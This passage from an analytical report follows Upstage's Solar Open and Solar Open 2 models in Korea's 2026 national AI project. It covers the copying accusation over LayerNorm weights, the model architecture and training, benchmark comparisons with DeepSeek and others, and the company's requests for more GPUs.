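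Upstage also said Solar Open more than doubled R1's results on CLIcK and on HAE-RAE, another test of Korean culture. This would put R1 below 40 on CLIcK. Since Solar Open's overall advantage in Korean was only 10%, it must have been level with R1 or behind it on much of the rest. Kim nevertheless called it "the most Korean yet global AI" and said it would help usher in "the era of Korea-style frontier AI".

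### The dispute over Solar Open's origin

On 1 January 2026, two days after the first presentation, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of submitting a tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air to a taxpayer-funded project. If he was right, Upstage had broken the rule that teams train their own models.

Ko's evidence was a similarity of 96.8% in the two models' LayerNorm weights. These are numbers that each layer uses to rescale the values passing through it. He had measured cosine similarity, which tests whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

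cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

This is a poor test for lists whose numbers are all positive and similar in size. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rises and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) falls, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first and gives −1.

Kim answered on 2 January at a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, which Upstage also streamed online. He said comparing LayerNorm weights was "like opening two different English dictionaries and pointing out that their contents are similar", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. He demanded an apology. Digital Today reported that he showed training logs and checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. These were better evidence than the dictionary analogy, because a model that starts from random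 numbers makes very poor predictions at first, unlike a copied one. He said that only about 80,000 of the 196,000 entries in Solar Open's vocabulary, or 41%, also appeared in GLM's, while related tokenizers usually share over 70%.

One of Kim's arguments was weak. He noted that the disputed weights made up 0.0004% of the model and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different, but Ko's analysis provided no evidence about the rest.

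Sionic AI then redid the comparison and withdrew its conclusion. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* reports a correlation with GLM-4.5-Air of about 0.01 for Solar Open and about 1.0 for INTELLECT-3, which another company built from GLM-4.5-Air. Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with Solar Open but a correlation of only 0.02. Sionic AI rightly added that LayerNorm weights alone can't establish where a model comes from, but the original case for copying no longer had any support.

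The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking further. He had also claimed that Upstage reused most of GLM's training code, but Kim replied that Zhipu AI had never published that code. Upstage had used some openly licensed code from Hugging Face to run the model, and it corrected the licence notice.

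### Whether to build from scratch

Kim used the session to define "from scratch", the term in dispute. He said a team building from scratch may borrow ideas for a model's design or the style of the code that runs it, but not another model's trained parameters. Solar Open meets this standard, though it draws a good deal on other laboratories' work. Upstage kept the model's expert layout close to those of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5, trained it on text generated by open models, and used GLM-4.5-Air's answers to help judge how hard its training questions were.

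In the first evaluation, in January 2026, NC AI came last and was due to be the only team to leave, but the government also disqualified Naver because its model processed images and sound with components from Alibaba's Qwen family. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage went through. According to Kan and colleagues, the government clarified what teams could borrow only after they had submitted their models. The rule allowed foreign designs but required teams to train every component themselves. Naver said it could replace the Qwen components with its own at any time.

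A reporter argued in a column in The Asia Business Daily that the government's emphasis on originality had hurt the reputation of open-source work. The reporter wrote that DeepSeek, which the whole effort sought to emulate, had used components from Google and OpenAI to save time, and that Korea would do better to adapt good open models and concentrate on specialised uses. The DeepSeek example only partly supports this, since DeepSeek borrowed methods but trained V3's parameters itself, much as Upstage did with Solar Open. Upstage's own record supports it better, because the company had built SOLAR 10.7B and Solar Pro cheaply from other companies' parameters. By January 2026 anyone could also download gpt-oss-120b, which beat Solar Open on most English tests and came close in Korean.

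Kan and colleagues give the main reply, which is that future access to open models is uncertain. Open licences are becoming stricter. For example, a company earning over $20 million a year from serving models must negotiate separately with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3. A laboratory that publishes its models today may also stop, leaving users with an ageing one. They conclude that only training one's own model on one's own GPUs fully removes the risk. That is a good reason for Korea to pay several teams to keep the skill of training large models, but a weaker reason to expel Naver over parts that the company said it could replace.

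## 2026: access to US models, Solar Open 2 and the remaining gap

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Four days later, at a press event in Seoul, Kim used the block to argue that Korea needs its own models.

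Kim said AI had become a national strategic asset, and that a country with the underlying technology could cut off supply whenever it chose. He argued that Korea could not simply switch to Chinese models, because China could do the same. He also saw an opening for Korea, which he said should become "a big shrimp", a reference to a Korean proverb that a shrimp gets hurt when whales fight. According to Digital Today, he said Korea's neutral image helped, and that many countries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia were contacting Upstage about designing AI together.

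The block on Fable 5 lasted 19 days. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reported. Mythos 5 returned only for selected US organisations, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

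The episode supports Kim's main point, since a foreign government withdrew a leading model almost overnight. But the practical loss was small. On the day Kim spoke, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 60 and Claude Opus 4.8, the best model still on sale, at 56. His point about China is weaker because China could withhold later open-weight models but could not switch off those a Korean company has already downloaded. Upstage also trains on American chips, so US export controls could stop it from expanding even if it never used an American model.

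### The request for tenfold support

Kim called the government's GPU programme timely but too small, and said support had to grow at least tenfold. The tenfold figure doesn't seem to come from a calculation. According to Ahn, Kim told reporters that Upstage was already putting all its resources into improving its models, and promised results in the second and third rounds that would satisfy the public.

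Ten times the project's budget of about $350 million would be $3.5 billion. Ten times the 480 GPUs Upstage had used for Solar Open would be 4,800, less than a third of the 15,000 that Lee Hwalsuk had already wanted in 2025.

The request fits the claim that Upstage gets more out of each chip than its rivals do, since an efficient company can also make good use of extra chips. But it is much harder to reconcile with the claim that a Korean firm can already match the leaders on a small budget. If 480 GPUs were enough for that, Upstage would not urgently need thousands more.

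Kim also had a financial interest in the answer. Upstage receives this support, and by June it had chosen an underwriter and was preparing to list its shares. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that Upstage also planned to spend its own money, putting more than half of the 560 billion won it had recently raised into GPUs and other training resources. At the exchange rate of its 2024 funding round, that is at least $200 million, more than half the budget of the national project.

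### How Solar Open 2 works

Upstage released Solar Open 2 on 22 July. It has 250B parameters and uses 15B for each token. Upstage had expected to enlarge the first Solar Open by copying layers, but it kept the 48 layers and raised the number of experts in each from 128 to 320.

The larger change was to attention, the part of a layer that draws on earlier text. In ordinary (softmax) attention, a layer compares each new token with every earlier one and has to keep a record of them all, so memory grows with the length of the text and computation with its square. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it at every token. This takes much less memory and computation, but it loses details. Solar Open 2 combines the two, with one softmax layer followed by three linear layers, repeated twelve times.

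The published dimensions show how much memory this saves. For each token, a softmax layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, which take 4,096 bytes at 16 bits each. At the model's maximum of 1,048,576 tokens, the record takes up:

- about 206 gigabytes if all 48 layers use softmax attention
- about 52 gigabytes if only 12 do

Upstage also changed how the linear layers correct their summaries. When new information arrives, a layer multiplies what it had stored in the same place by 1 − *β*. Many designs keep *β* between 0 and 1, so old content can only fade. Upstage lets *β* go up to 2, so the factor can be negative and reverse a wrong entry. In trials on a 10B model, this change cut the training text needed by only about 1%. Most of the saving came from using linear attention without the usual markers of each token's position. With all the changes, the trial model reached 55% on MMLU after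 210 billion tokens, compared with 671 billion for the old design.

Upstage copied 5.69 billion of Solar Open 2's parameters, or 2.3%, from the first Solar Open. In another trial, copying parameters let the model reach a given prediction error after 12.6 billion training tokens instead of 21.5 billion. The difference is under 0.1% of the full training run, so the copying helped little unless the advantage kept growing.

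The full run used about 11.9 trillion tokens, selected from a cleaned pool of 20 trillion. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, it took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter less than the first Solar Open. Upstage built a much stronger model with less computation, which is good evidence for Kim's argument about efficiency, although the estimate excludes the extensive later training.

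### Training on office work

Much of that later training was for agents, meaning models that carry out a task in several steps with software tools. Upstage built a system called OfficeVerse to produce office assignments, because real ones are mostly confidential. It works roughly as follows:

1. The system picks one of 11 industries and one of 12 types of task, and turns public data into the spreadsheets and documents a worker would receive.
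2. It writes the assignment and a marking scheme, and discards tasks that contradict their own attachments.
3. Existing models attempt the task and produce an Excel, Word, PowerPoint or PDF file.
4. Programs check whatever has a definite answer, and a language model marks the rest. Good attempts become training examples, and the same marks serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Upstage trained twelve specialist models for this and other fields, then combined their skills in one general model. The general model wrote answers, and Upstage trained it to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each token. Because it was trained on its own answers, the general model also learned how to continue after making a mistake.

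The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* compares the model with several open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284B parameters, is the closest in size and quality.

| Test | Language | Solar Open | Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | English | 66.2 | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | English | 56.5 | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | English | 15.4 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
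| Terminal Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | English | 2.3 | 28.3 | 34.1 |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | English | 7.4 | 19.6 | 22.3 |
| CLIcK (culture and language) | Korean | 78.9 | 90.7 | 89.2 |
| KBL (law) | Korean | 65.5 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| KorMedMCQA (medicine) | Korean | 84.4 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Ko-GDPval (office documents) | Korean | 3.4 | 86.8 | 85.0 |

Solar Open 2 is much better than its predecessor, especially at agent work. Against DeepSeek V4 Flash, it won 3 of 16 English tests, tied one and lost 12, mostly by small margins. It averaged 85.4 on nine Korean tests, half a point ahead of DeepSeek. Upstage wrote three of the nine, but Solar Open 2 still leads without them, by 83.9 to 83.6. Its lead was much clearer in a blind comparison of 835 replies in Korean conversations, where judges preferred Solar Open 2 in 44.1% of cases and DeepSeek in 26.6%.

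Upstage gave most attention to Ko-GDPval, where Solar Open 2 came within 0.1 points of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. But Upstage wrote the 170-task test itself and had trained its model on thousands of similar assignments with similar marking schemes. It removed overlapping tasks from the training data, which rules out simple copying, but the model still had the advantage of training on similar work. The only closed models in the Korean comparison were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both small, cheap versions.

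### Two GPUs against sixteen

According to Ahn's *Upstage Releases Solar Open 2 for the National Project's Second Round* (2026), Kim said at the launch that some recent models need 16 Nvidia B200 GPUs, while Solar Open 2 runs on two. Each B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, and whether two are enough depends on how many bits the model uses for each parameter.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for 250B parameters | B200s needed |
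|---|---|---|
| 16 | 500 GB | 3 |
| 8 | 250 GB | 2 |
| 4 | 125 GB | 1 |

Kim's claim therefore requires a compressed version. At 8 bits, two B200s hold the parameters and still have room for the 52-gigabyte record of a million-token text. Upstage's partner Nota AI presented a 4-bit version at the same event, and Nota AI's chief technology officer said the model lost very little quality. According to Nota AI's *Solar Open2 250B*, that version runs only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, so a company with older H100s can't use it.

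The figure of 16 GPUs is fair for the largest open models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up 2,400 gigabytes at 8 bits. That requires 14 B200s, and so two standard servers of eight. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need nine B200s at 8 bits and five at 4 bits. But DeepSeek V4 Flash also fits on two at 8 bits, so a customer who wants a good model on two GPUs has a free Chinese alternative.

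### The June claims of parity

Kim had made his boldest comparisons before the release. On 30 May he announced on Facebook that an unfinished Solar model had passed 40 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to AI Scroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*. At the June event Upstage said the preview had scored 44.4 on version 4.0 of the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kim stressed that an outside tester had measured the score, and set a target of at least 45 for the final version.

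OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, so even if the comparison was exact, Upstage was level with models that were ten and four months old. The match with Sonnet 4.6 is also doubtful. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb pairs Sonnet 4.6 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in late April 2026 and scored 52. If those two models were level on version 4.0, a score of 44.4 matches only a weaker setting of Sonnet.

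The scores in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from 30 April, give a better idea of Upstage's position. The best open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, scored 54, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60. Solar Open 2's preview was almost ten points behind Kimi and MiMo and almost sixteen behind GPT-5.5.

Upstage also reported a score of 98% on Tau2Bench, compared with 96.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 98.5% for Fable 5. The test has models use software tools to handle simulated customer-service requests. The standard telecom set, which Artificial Analysis used, has 114 tasks, so all three models are within three tasks of each other. When strong models all score this high, the test can show that a model is competent at such tasks, but it can't rank the models or show that Solar Open 2 works as well as Fable 5 on other tasks.

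On the day Kim spoke, Artificial Analysis replaced the test in version 4.1 of its index with a harder banking test that would "better separate frontier models". Solar Open 2 later scored 19.6% on the new test in Upstage's own measurements.

The change also shows why scores from different versions aren't comparable. The index is a weighted average:

Index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here each *s* is a model's score on one test and each *w* is that test's weight. The banking test had a weight of 14%, so replacing a score of 98 with 19.6 lowers the total by 11 points, even though the model is the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 52 to 44 with the new version. Comparing Upstage's 44.4 with DeepSeek's new 44 would have made the two models look equal, but they were almost eight points apart when scored on the same version.

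LLMBase's *Solar Open2 250B*, which dates from the period of version 4.1.1, lists the released Solar Open 2 at 37.4. Opper's *Solar Open2 250B*, from September, after further changes, lists it at 24.7. The model had not got worse, and we can't tell from either number whether Upstage reached its target of 45 on the old scale.

Upstage's commercial model, Solar Pro 4, can be compared more directly with its rivals. According to Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026), it scored 42 in August, up from 14 for Solar Pro 3. The latest DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 52, and Claude Opus 5, the leader that month, scored 63. Upstage charged $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek charged $0.14 and $0.28. Upstage had sold its small models as the cheaper choice in 2025, but now a Chinese model scored higher and was cheaper.

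### The second evaluation and the third round

Upstage passed the national project's second evaluation on 18 August, along with LG AI Research and SK Telecom. The government eliminated Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees, which it had added to replace Naver. Kan and colleagues were "shocked", because Motif had the best benchmark results of the four. On the Artificial Analysis index, its model, Motif 3, scored ten points higher than Upstage's and also beat the best American open-weight models. But Motif came last in both expert review and user testing, which together made up 60% of the score.

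Kan and colleagues criticise the user testing because it wasn't blind, so testers could favour famous names. They also heard that the experts worried about Motif's technology leaving Korea through foreign investors. If so, the experts were inconsistent, since Upstage had American investors too.

Motif is better evidence than Upstage that a small Korean company can compete. It had raised $17 million and had 768 B200s, and Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. Upstage had much more money and a weaker model, so chips can't have been the only thing holding it back, which weakens the case for a tenfold increase.

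For the third round, Upstage's consortium doubled its training servers from 60 to 120. At eight GPUs per server, as in the first round, that makes 960 GPUs. Hwang Eun-jin of Lablup, the partner that runs the cluster, told ZDNet Korea in October that the number of spare servers had grown from three to seven. One broken server can halt the whole run, and continuing with fewer servers would mean dividing the work again. The spares normally generate data or evaluate models. When a server fails, an automatic system moves a spare into the run, and training resumes in 20 to 30 minutes.

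Hwang also warned that serving large models takes many GPUs, which small companies can't easily get. She wanted the government to support smaller models and subsidise the chips for running them. Kim had made much the same case for small models in 2024 and 2025, before the national project gave Upstage a reason to build large ones.

### Other sources of chips and customers

Upstage also looked for chips outside the project, agreeing in March 2026 to use AMD's MI355 GPUs, to be delivered in stages over a year. Lee Gyu-lee's *Upstage deepens partnership with AMD to power sovereign AI push* (2026) quotes Kim as saying that AMD's chips and domestic infrastructure could make Korea "a genuinely competitive force in global AI". The agreement makes Upstage less dependent on Nvidia, but it still relies on a US supplier.

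The Korean company FuriosaAI offers more independence, though only for running models. According to *Daum's AI Summaries Run on FuriosaAI's NPU* (Jung, 2026), the company's chips have run Solar since July for the AI search summaries on Daum, a web portal Upstage had acquired. This could take a lot of work off scarce GPUs. Kim calculated that 10 million daily visitors making ten searches each would produce 100 million requests a day.

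A partnership with the Canadian company Cohere, announced in November, covers products and sales. Upstage will combine Solar and its document software with Cohere's platform for office agents, according to The Korea Herald's *Upstage teams up with Canada's Cohere for sovereign AI solutions* (2026). The partnership fits Kim's argument that neutrality attracts partners from outside the United States and China. However, Upstage's best-known foreign investors are still American. On 9 November, it said Nvidia would join Amazon and AMD as an investor, according to Yoo's *Upstage Secures Nvidia Investment* (2026).

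### The year-end goal

In June Kim had also set the goal of making the best open-source model by the end of 2026. Upstage had not reached it by early December. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index as of 3 December. In August, Solar Open 2 also trailed another Korean open-weight model, Motif 3.

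In Artificial Analysis's September results, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 led the open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash came third with 42, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36. If Opper's score of 24.7 for Solar Open 2 is from the same version of the index, the model was about 17 points behind third place.

Korea as a whole had done better. In August Artificial Analysis called it the "clear third" in AI after the United States and China. Bae Kyung-hoon, who had left LG AI Research to become science minister, welcomed the ranking but said there was still a long way to go, according to Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status*.

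Kim seems to have made no new public comparison with the leading models between the July launch and early December. On 3 December Upstage released two Korean tests of whether a model's answers are up to date, for example on interest rates or sports records, according to Edaily's *Upstage Releases Two Tests of How Current Korean LLM Answers Are* (2026). Upstage's remaining chance of meeting Kim's goal was its model for the third round, after which the government planned to choose the final two teams.
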